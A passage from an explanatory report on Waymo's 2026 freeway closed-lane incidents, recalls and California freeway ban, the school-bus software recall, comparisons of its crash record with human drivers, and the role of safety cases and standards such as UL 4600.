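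Shanghai has gone further on recovery. Its rules for test and demonstration vehicles, in effect since 30 October 2026, require a company to send staff to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide. Each remote safety officer may supervise one car by default, or up to three with approval. A company with ten recovery crews could easily meet the 15-minute limit if one car broke down, but it would need many more crews if a hundred broke down at once.

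## California's freeway ban on Waymo in November 2026

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways because they kept driving into lanes that road crews had closed. Waymo had sent every affected car a software update in June to stop this. The weakness Waymo's cars shared was in their driving software, whereas the robotaxis in Wuhan may have stopped because they lost a service they shared.

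### From Phoenix to the June recall

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones at the edge of a closed lane and into active roadworks.

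This chronology comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. The report gives two possible causes. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The report has no example of such a hazard, but a plausible one is a slow lorry ahead. A car might swerve round the lorry, through a gap in the cones and into the construction zone.

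In one of the May incidents, a Waymo carrying a couple in San Francisco sped through a construction zone while police chased it (Wilkins, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, 2026).

Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving again the day after the seven cars entered the roadworks. On 8 June the company decided to recall all 3,871 cars with its fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver. A recall is the legal procedure for correcting a safety defect. Waymo carried out this one by installing new software, so no car had to visit a garage. It owns the whole fleet, so it had no other owners to notify.

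### What the June update changed

The update improved the software's recognition of freeway construction zones and gave them priority over other freeway hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. For a car that brakes at 6 m/s², slowing from 30 m/s to 15 m/s beforehand cuts the stopping distance from 75 m to 19 m.

Cars that detected a possible construction zone would also respond better to emergency vehicles. Outside the software, Waymo improved how it identified planned roadworks in advance and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

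Much of this depends on the software detecting the construction zone. If it doesn't, the car doesn't slow down, and its response to a police car doesn't improve either. Advance information about roadworks depends less on detection, because it can keep a car away from a closure that its cameras would miss. But it covers only planned closures that someone has recorded correctly.

Waymo installed the update between 16 and 29 June and told NHTSA it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. According to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026), freeway rides returned in late July. Both dates could be right if the cars drove without paying passengers for the first month.

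### The incidents in November

Eight cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to the recall documents that Rivers describes. They probably include three that drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November.

The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 came up behind a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a police car with its lights on zigzags slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Police often do this so that a crew can clear debris or a crash ahead. The Waymo tried to pass and briefly drove on to the shoulder before police blocked its way.

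Waymo updated its software that same day to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", a phrase Wilkins quotes from the recall notice. The wording suggests that the update was meant more to keep cars away from closures than to improve how they behaved at them. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones.

The California DMV's order took effect on 11 November. It changed Waymo's permit to exclude freeways (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*) and covers both driverless tests and passenger trips. The order became public on 17 November. That day, Waymo said it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). This restriction ended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order did not apply.

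Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November and announced them the next day, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). At the end of the month, it was still working on a lasting fix for the closed-lane problem.

The other recall followed a collision. A Waymo was following an officer's directions at a junction when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and the car apparently did not stay stopped. The software needs to keep obeying a signal after it loses sight of the person who gave it, as a human driver would. Waymo completed the software update to fix this on 6 November.

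### The same mistake in every car

Most of the cars that entered closed lanes did so in groups. If the autumn total includes the three on Route 101, 18 of the 24 entries that Waymo listed in its two recall reports happened on four days.

Independent mistakes would rarely cluster like this. If one Waymo mishandles an arrangement of cones, several others may well do the same. Small differences in light and surrounding traffic probably explain why some get through correctly. Human drivers also sometimes make mistakes in groups, such as following one another into the wrong lane.

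Shared software also makes a mistake much easier to correct than it would be among human drivers. Waymo changed the behaviour of 3,871 cars in two weeks, including cars in cities where the fault had never appeared. However, an incomplete correction reaches every car just as quickly and leaves the whole fleet with the same weakness.

### Why the June update was not enough

In the autumn, according to a description Wilkins quotes, the cars were "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. The description doesn't explain why the error persisted after the June update.

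One likely reason is that closures vary widely. The cars in Phoenix drove past signs at a ramp, while those in the Bay Area drove between cones from the next lane. A crew may also use barrels, flares or a lorry with a flashing arrow, leave gaps for its own vehicles, and move the closure along the road overnight. Training on the spring's incidents should help with closures that look similar but may help little with others.

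The traffic break on Interstate 280 was different again, because a moving police car held back the traffic. The June update improved the response to emergency vehicles only when a Waymo car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so the improvement would not have applied on an ordinary stretch of freeway.

The fleet had also changed. The June recall covered only the fifth-generation driving system, but the November recalls also covered the sixth. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) lists both generations, so some sixth-generation cars were in the fleet by May. But Waymo said the June recall included the cars that could use freeways without a driver, so the newer cars presumably started driving on freeways without a driver after that recall. Tests of the June update on older cars would be weaker evidence about the newer ones.

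It is also hard to prove that an error is gone. If the update reduced the error to one closure in 200, and Waymo then tested it at 100 different closures, the cars would have a 61% chance of passing every test. If the fleet then met 40 different closures a day, it would still enter one about every five days, close to the actual rate in October.

The public figures also don't show how much the update helped. Waymo listed 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These counts aren't directly comparable, because the fleet grew between the two periods and Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. A fair comparison would require the number of closures that the cars passed correctly in each period.

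Engineers can't eliminate missed closures just by making the detector more sensitive. If the software treats every cone as a possible closure, it may brake hard for a few cones that a crew left on the shoulder, with traffic close behind at 30 m/s.

### The school-bus recall

An update can also cause a new error in driving behavior that engineers did not mean to change. Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, but in autumn 2025 some Waymos stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early.

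NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the error to an interaction between two software functions. One was meant to keep Waymo's cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had not caused the problem before. The other predicted what other road users would do, and a release dated 20 August changed it. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting Waymo was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, so the Waymo moved off to clear the path.

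Engineers who tested only the accuracy of the new predictions could easily have missed this error, because it appeared when the output of one function changed the behaviour of the other. Each function had a sensible purpose. The freeway fault in May was similar in one respect, because there too the software could put a reasonable aim, avoiding a hazard, ahead of a more important one.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo gradually installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars so that waiting for a school bus took priority over clearing the way. By then the error had led to 12 citations but no collisions.

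This correction may not have worked either. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether it was adequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. St-Pierre reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six.

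Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices and reports it. The later incidents could also have a different cause from the one Waymo corrected, and finding their causes is part of the inquiry.

### Acting before anyone was hurt

In its defence, Waymo says the incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. Potter reports that the company called them "largely isolated incidents", and it also says its cars have a much lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers. The incidents were rare compared with the number of trips Waymo's cars make, but "isolated" is a poor description because the cars entered closed lanes in groups, in spring and again in autumn.

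DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that Waymo's freeway driving was an "imminent hazard". The DMV based its case on the cars repeatedly entering active construction zones, with workers and equipment present, even after the restrictions and corrective measures that followed the May incidents.

Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 autumn entries, but that is weak evidence of safety. By the method Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths, 11 entries without a collision rule out, with 95% confidence, only a collision risk above about 24% per entry. The true risk could be far lower, since the cars can still detect and avoid people after entering a closed lane. But if a worker steps out from behind a lorry, a car at freeway speed may have less than the 75 m it needs to stop.

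A company's average crash rate can also fail to reflect a rare danger in one kind of place. Waiting for the first injury would have been hard to justify, because Waymo's cars had continued to enter closed lanes after the company tried a correction, and the people most at risk had not chosen to ride in the cars.

The ban clearly reduces the danger to freeway crews from Waymo's cars, but whether it makes travel safer overall depends partly on how people who rode Waymo on freeways travel instead. Their trips now either take longer on surface streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians, or go by human-driven car.

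### Restricting where the cars may drive

Removing freeways narrows the cars' operational design domain. Dispatch and routing software can enforce the limit without recognising a single cone. Several organisations can bring about a restriction or a correction, at different speeds:

| Method | Time taken in 2026 | Who decides when to return to freeways |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo restricts its own cars | 1 day after the 18 May incidents | Waymo |
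| California DMV changes the permit | 6 days after the Route 101 incident | California DMV |
| Waymo corrects the software in a federal recall | 21 days from 18 May to the recall decision, 42 days to the last update | Waymo, unless a regulator restricts it |

Waymo can act fastest because it controls the fleet and sees the data first. It described its May restriction as voluntary in a statement reported by Quartz (2026). A voluntary restriction can take effect quickly and cover every state, but the company losing money from it also decides when to end it. After the November order, Waymo could no longer make that decision alone in California.

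The California DMV's power over Waymo comes from its regulations, which require a company to have a permit to deploy driverless cars on public roads and to apply for an amendment to change its operating limits. The agency enlarged Waymo's permitted area on 21 November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Less than a year later, it used the same permit to bar Waymo from freeways.

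Under the state's new rules, police have the milder power to cite the company for a traffic violation by one of its cars, as California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* explains. A citation records the violation but doesn't stop the rest of the fleet from making the same mistake.

A freeway ban doesn't fix the underlying fault. Waymo's cars still encounter cones and closed lanes on city streets, though usually at lower speeds. The ban can also conflict with other instructions. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if police divert traffic onto a highway where the car isn't allowed to drive. Turning back may be impossible, and stopping would block the diversion, so the software needs a rule for such cases.

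Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has given no timetable. The order still allows Waymo to gather evidence by testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

The amount of evidence Waymo needs depends on how small a risk the state will accept. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need to test them at about 3,000 different closures without an error. Sending 20 cars past the same cones would provide little more evidence than sending one. If the test cars met 50 new closures a week, testing would take more than a year, and each major software update would raise doubts about the earlier results. Simulation could speed this up if the simulated roadworks were as varied and untidy as real ones.

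Specialists make the tests safer but harder to interpret. If a specialist brakes as the car approaches a closed lane, engineers can't tell from the drive alone whether the car would have entered it. They can replay the recorded approach in simulation without the intervention, and they should count a simulated entry as a failure.

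## Waymo's crash record and safety case

When California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, the company replied that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That is almost certainly true on city streets. But crash counts don't include blocked roads, and they cover only software already in use. Waymo relies on a safety case to decide whether new software is ready.

### The figures through June 2026

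Waymo's September 2026 release covers more than 270 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver through June, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the cars' crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages and differences on Waymo's data page. The ranges account for chance in Waymo's counts but not for uncertainty in the human benchmark.

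| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The last row has the widest range because it is based on only three crashes. Even so, chance could explain the difference only if the human benchmark were more than six times too high.

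Waymo's cars avoid some kinds of crash much better than others. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where human drivers would have had 404. The gap was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, 88 against 169, probably because a car can do little about the driver behind it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. The review found only one crash in which a moving Waymo hit someone and could plausibly bear some responsibility. In that crash, the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before striking a child near a school in Santa Monica.

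The review relied on descriptions written by Waymo, which can be misleading. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model read crash reports from all American operators and decide which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the automated car was the striker, but the model identified it as the striker in only seven. Jang therefore used the contact points for the main analysis of rear-end crashes. In the more severe ones, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, compared with 100 for human drivers.

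### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers is a crash for each of them. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, so counting crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

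Waymo then corrects for crashes that nobody reported to the police. A federal study estimated that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the recorded number by 0.68. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the figures for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries. Police probably miss some of those crashes too, which would make these comparisons slightly unfavourable to Waymo.

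Waymo also adjusts the human benchmark for where in a city its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their city average is 1.6. A robotaxi fleet that does four-fifths of its driving downtown should instead be compared with a benchmark of 3.4. Otherwise it would look dangerous just because it drives more where crashes are common.

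This adjustment matters most in San Francisco, which accounts for about 59% of the injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), gives a rate of only 1.27 for San Francisco. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes explains nearly all the difference between the two sets of benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still about 3.6 times as high after that correction. Much of the remaining gap is probably due to geography, because IIHS used the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts its cars serve. Even against the IIHS benchmark, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 47% lower.

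Neither benchmark fully accounts for speed. In the IIHS data, which run to the end of 2024, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues warn that these shares don't measure relative risk, because nobody has the mileage for each speed limit. Still, the difference suggests that Waymo's cars did more of their driving on slow streets, where crashes hurt fewer people. Weighting by district only partly corrects for this, since fast and slow roads often run through the same district. Darkness probably has the opposite effect, because a larger share of Waymo's crashes happened after dark, when driving is more dangerous, and Waymo's benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day.

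### The independent study and the empty cars

Several peer-reviewed papers established Waymo's method. Scanlon and colleagues published the benchmarks in 2024, and Kusano and colleagues applied them to 7.1 million miles that year and to 56.7 million in 2025. Waymo researchers led all three papers. Di Lillo and colleagues, working with the reinsurer Swiss Re, used insurance claims instead of police records. To address the objection that human drivers often have older cars, a later Swiss Re study of 25 million miles compared Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from recent model years. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims.

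IIHS took a different approach to the reporting problem, which is that companies must tell the federal government about scrapes no ordinary driver would report. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 977 incidents involving driverless and supervised cars and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. Driverless Waymos had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles, which is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had (95% range, 60% to 75%). They had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile.

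The method involves judgement, but its errors probably make Waymo look worse. Police were involved in only 68% of the crashes that the researchers were confident a person would report. The study also found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often per mile than they did human-driven vehicles, though the uncertainty range just includes no difference. This is some evidence against the common suspicion that cautious robotaxis brake oddly and get hit from behind.

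IIHS could compare only Waymo with human drivers. No national rule requires companies to report their mileage, and the others publish little or none.

About half the Waymos in these crashes were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. Jang found that among comparable crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. Counting only the driverless cars with passengers raises the 28% to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. In reply, Waymo makes the good point that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

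Empty cars also add traffic. Hubbard reported that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If a robotaxi drives two miles for every private-car mile it replaces, the 82% reduction per mile becomes about 64% per trip, which would still be a large benefit. Waymo argues that its service could cause a net increase in crashes only if it increased driving by more than 80%, but the threshold is higher by its own figures. At 18% of the human crash rate, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every mile they replaced.

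### What the mileage can prove about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. If a fleet drives n miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper bound on its fatal crash rate is 3/n, by the arithmetic Kalra and Paddock used. The American road death rate has recently been roughly 1.1 to 1.2 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need about 250 to 270 million miles without a fatal crash to bring its upper bound below that rate. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June.

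However, people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person was killed. NBC Bay Area described it as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. (An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, but a safety driver was behind the wheel.)

In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian. Less than a second later, another vehicle hit the motorcyclist and drove off, according to a Waymo spokesperson quoted by Boing Boing (2025). In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, police said, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

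None of these accounts suggests that the Waymo caused the death, but the official count includes crashes regardless of fault. The federal report on the Tempe crash, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, lists a fatality, a motorcycle and a Waymo making a right turn. Waymo's comparison counts such a crash as "serious injury or worse" if something touched the Waymo and the police report records a serious injury or a death. Waymo's figures for each city imply two such crashes in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area, so these three probably include the first two deaths. The Dallas crash happened after the comparison's June cut-off, in a city it does not yet cover.

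Ignoring fault is reasonable, because the human figures ignore it too. It does mean that 3/n no longer applies, since each fatal crash raises the bound:

| Fatal crashes so far | 95% upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.1 per 100 million | Miles needed to show a rate below 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 272 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 431 million | 215 million |
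| 2 | 6.3/n | 572 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 705 million | 352 million |

The last column is the fairer comparison. It uses data from Teoh and colleagues, who counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on surface streets in the cities where Waymo operated. Like Waymo's count, theirs includes every driver involved, whereas the national rate counts deaths and includes freeways.

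Waymo narrowly failed this test in June, when it had two fatal crashes and needed 286 million miles. At the human rate, its fleet would have had about six fatal crashes, and there was about a 6% chance of having two or fewer by luck. The Dallas death raised the requirement to 352 million miles, which the fleet probably passed in the autumn. If there have been no other deaths, Waymo can probably now show that its cars are in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers on similar streets. Showing that the rate is below the national one will take about twice as many miles, provided nobody else dies.

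### Changing software, new roads and blocked streets

These calculations treat the fleet as one unchanging driver, although Waymo keeps replacing the software. The company replies that car-safety researchers routinely group different versions of a technology, and that splitting the miles by software version would leave too few in each group. A better answer is that the reduction in injury crashes was also 82% in Waymo's earlier data, which ran through December 2025. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by then, a figure that *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) uses to calculate crash rates. The reduction over the newest 100 million miles must therefore have been about the same, despite the new software.

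So average safety has held up, but a rare fault in one release could go unnoticed in the average. For example, the error that made Waymos pass stopped school buses in autumn 2025 caused no known collisions, so it does not appear in these figures.

Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's matched benchmark makes the comparison with human drivers fair on those roads, but it doesn't measure how safely the cars would drive elsewhere. The best evidence that the record carries over comes from the newer cities. Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in Austin and 87% fewer in Atlanta. (IIHS had found a crash rate in Austin 3% above that of human drivers, but from only two crashes.) None of the five areas in the comparison gets much snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways, where the cars kept entering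 closed lanes.

It also leaves out some crashes that a Waymo helps to cause. On a rainy day in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US Route 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Understanding AI reports that just over two minutes later, an SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

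Nobody hit the Waymo, so this crash would not have counted even on an ordinary street. Waymo has a defensible reason for excluding such crashes, since police data also leave out vehicles that nothing touched. But the exclusion favours drivers who stop in bad places more often, and Understanding AI concluded that bad stops were Waymo's main weakness.

San Francisco's blackout caused 1,593 long stops by Waymo cars, but Waymo's comparison would include a stop only if it led to a collision with the car. If a patient died because a row of Waymos blocked the road and delayed an ambulance, the death would not appear in any of the company's categories.

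On the record so far, 841 fewer injury crashes probably matter much more than some blocked streets, although nobody has published an estimate of the harm from delays. But the crash reduction is a poor reason not to measure the delays, because Waymo can fix its stopping problems without giving up any of that reduction. Teoh and colleagues similarly note that beating the benchmark of average human driving does not by itself make a car safe, because that average includes drunk and distracted driving.

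### From one claim to its evidence

Crash data become available only after people have shared the road with the software, so a safety case has to convince the company, and ideally an outsider, before release. The main claim in Waymo's safety case is that its driverless service presents no unreasonable risk. Waymo's engineers divide the possible hazards among the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the way the company operates it, and they set criteria that each new release must meet.

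One claim about driving behaviour might be that a Waymo avoids a crash at least as well as an alert human would when another driver runs a red light. For this comparison, Waymo uses a model of a sober driver who is watching the danger, which is a stricter standard than the average driver in the crash statistics.

Engineers start with a hazard analysis, in which they work out how the claim could be false. For example, a lorry may hide the other car, or the software may wrongly predict that the driver will stop. Each possibility leads to a design requirement or a test. Staff can then stage the conflict with real vehicles on a closed course. This tests the actual brakes, tyres and sensors, but only in as many variations as staff have time to set up.

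In simulation, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its software. When the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided every crash. This is unsurprising in part, because software that obeys red lights will not cause a crash by running one. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of the crashes. Waymo later simulated a smaller set of these crashes with both its software and a model of an alert human driver. The software avoided 75% of them, and the human model avoided 62.5%.

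After release, monitoring tests the claim against real traffic. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at junctions, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had, which strongly supports the claim. A rise in Waymo's count would be a reason to reopen the argument, even if the simulation results still looked good.

Waymo's safety case covers only the hazards on its list, and engineers can misjudge the evidence it depends on. Waymo had reason to think that its June update had fixed the problem of cars entering closed freeway lanes, but its cars then entered more of them. Waymo has published its approach and many supporting studies, but not the complete case, so outsiders cannot judge whether its limits for approving a release are strict enough.

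### UL 4600, the United Nations and the auditors

The main standard for such arguments is UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020. Philip Koopman, one of the critics of Mobileye's distance rules, led the drafting. The standard requires a developer to write a safety case that covers long lists of subjects, from sensor faults to maintenance, and to justify any omission. It also calls for indicators that would show in service if a claim was wrong, such as how often a car brakes late for pedestrians. It does not set an acceptable crash rate or prescribe particular road tests.

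UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who may work for the developer if the company protects the assessor's independence. This is better than letting engineers approve their own work but weaker than an outside audit. The standard is voluntary in the United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA mostly acts after something has gone wrong.

In January 2026, a United Nations working party approved a draft global regulation on automated driving that would give governments a larger role in assessing safety. It sent the draft to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. The draft requires a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, tests on tracks and public roads, and reports on problems in service. In countries that approve vehicles before sale, including Japan and the members of the European Union, a public authority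 or a testing body it appoints would examine the safety case. New UN vehicle regulations usually take effect more than six months after the vote, so manufacturers would not have to comply before 2027. The United States is outside that approval system, and a parallel UN text would bind American companies only if the government wrote it into national law.

An independent auditor found that Waymo's remote assistance programme followed industry best practice. This is useful evidence about procedures and training, but an audit of how staff answer each question could miss the risk of a backlog like the one during the San Francisco blackout.

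### Whether any safety case covers the fleet

No robotaxi company appears to have published a safety case for its fleet as a whole. Waymo's approach comes closest in how it treats operations, and its release criteria cover cars that get stuck as well as collisions. But Waymo describes using it to decide whether a given version of the software and hardware is ready. A version can pass for one car, or for fifty, and still overwhelm the remote staff when a thousand cars use it.

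UL 4600 does not prevent a company from making claims about the fleet. China's new standard goes further and requires manufacturers to update their safety file when the fleet grows, though a company could do so without analysing how its cars interact.

A claim about the fleet could be as specific as the one about red lights. For example, a company might claim that during a citywide power cut, none of its cars will block a traffic lane for more than two minutes while waiting for a remote assistant to answer. In a hazard analysis, engineers would list what the cars share, including servers, phone networks and remote assistants. They could simulate a thousand cars sending questions to the real number of assistants, then run a drill with the support centre. Once the cars were in service, the company would publish how long each stop lasted and what it blocked.

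Mileage would do little to prove such a claim, as with a failure of shared servers. Ten blackouts without a failure would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 26% per blackout. The argument would have to rest mainly on the analysis, simulations and drills, so an auditor would need to be able to examine all of them.
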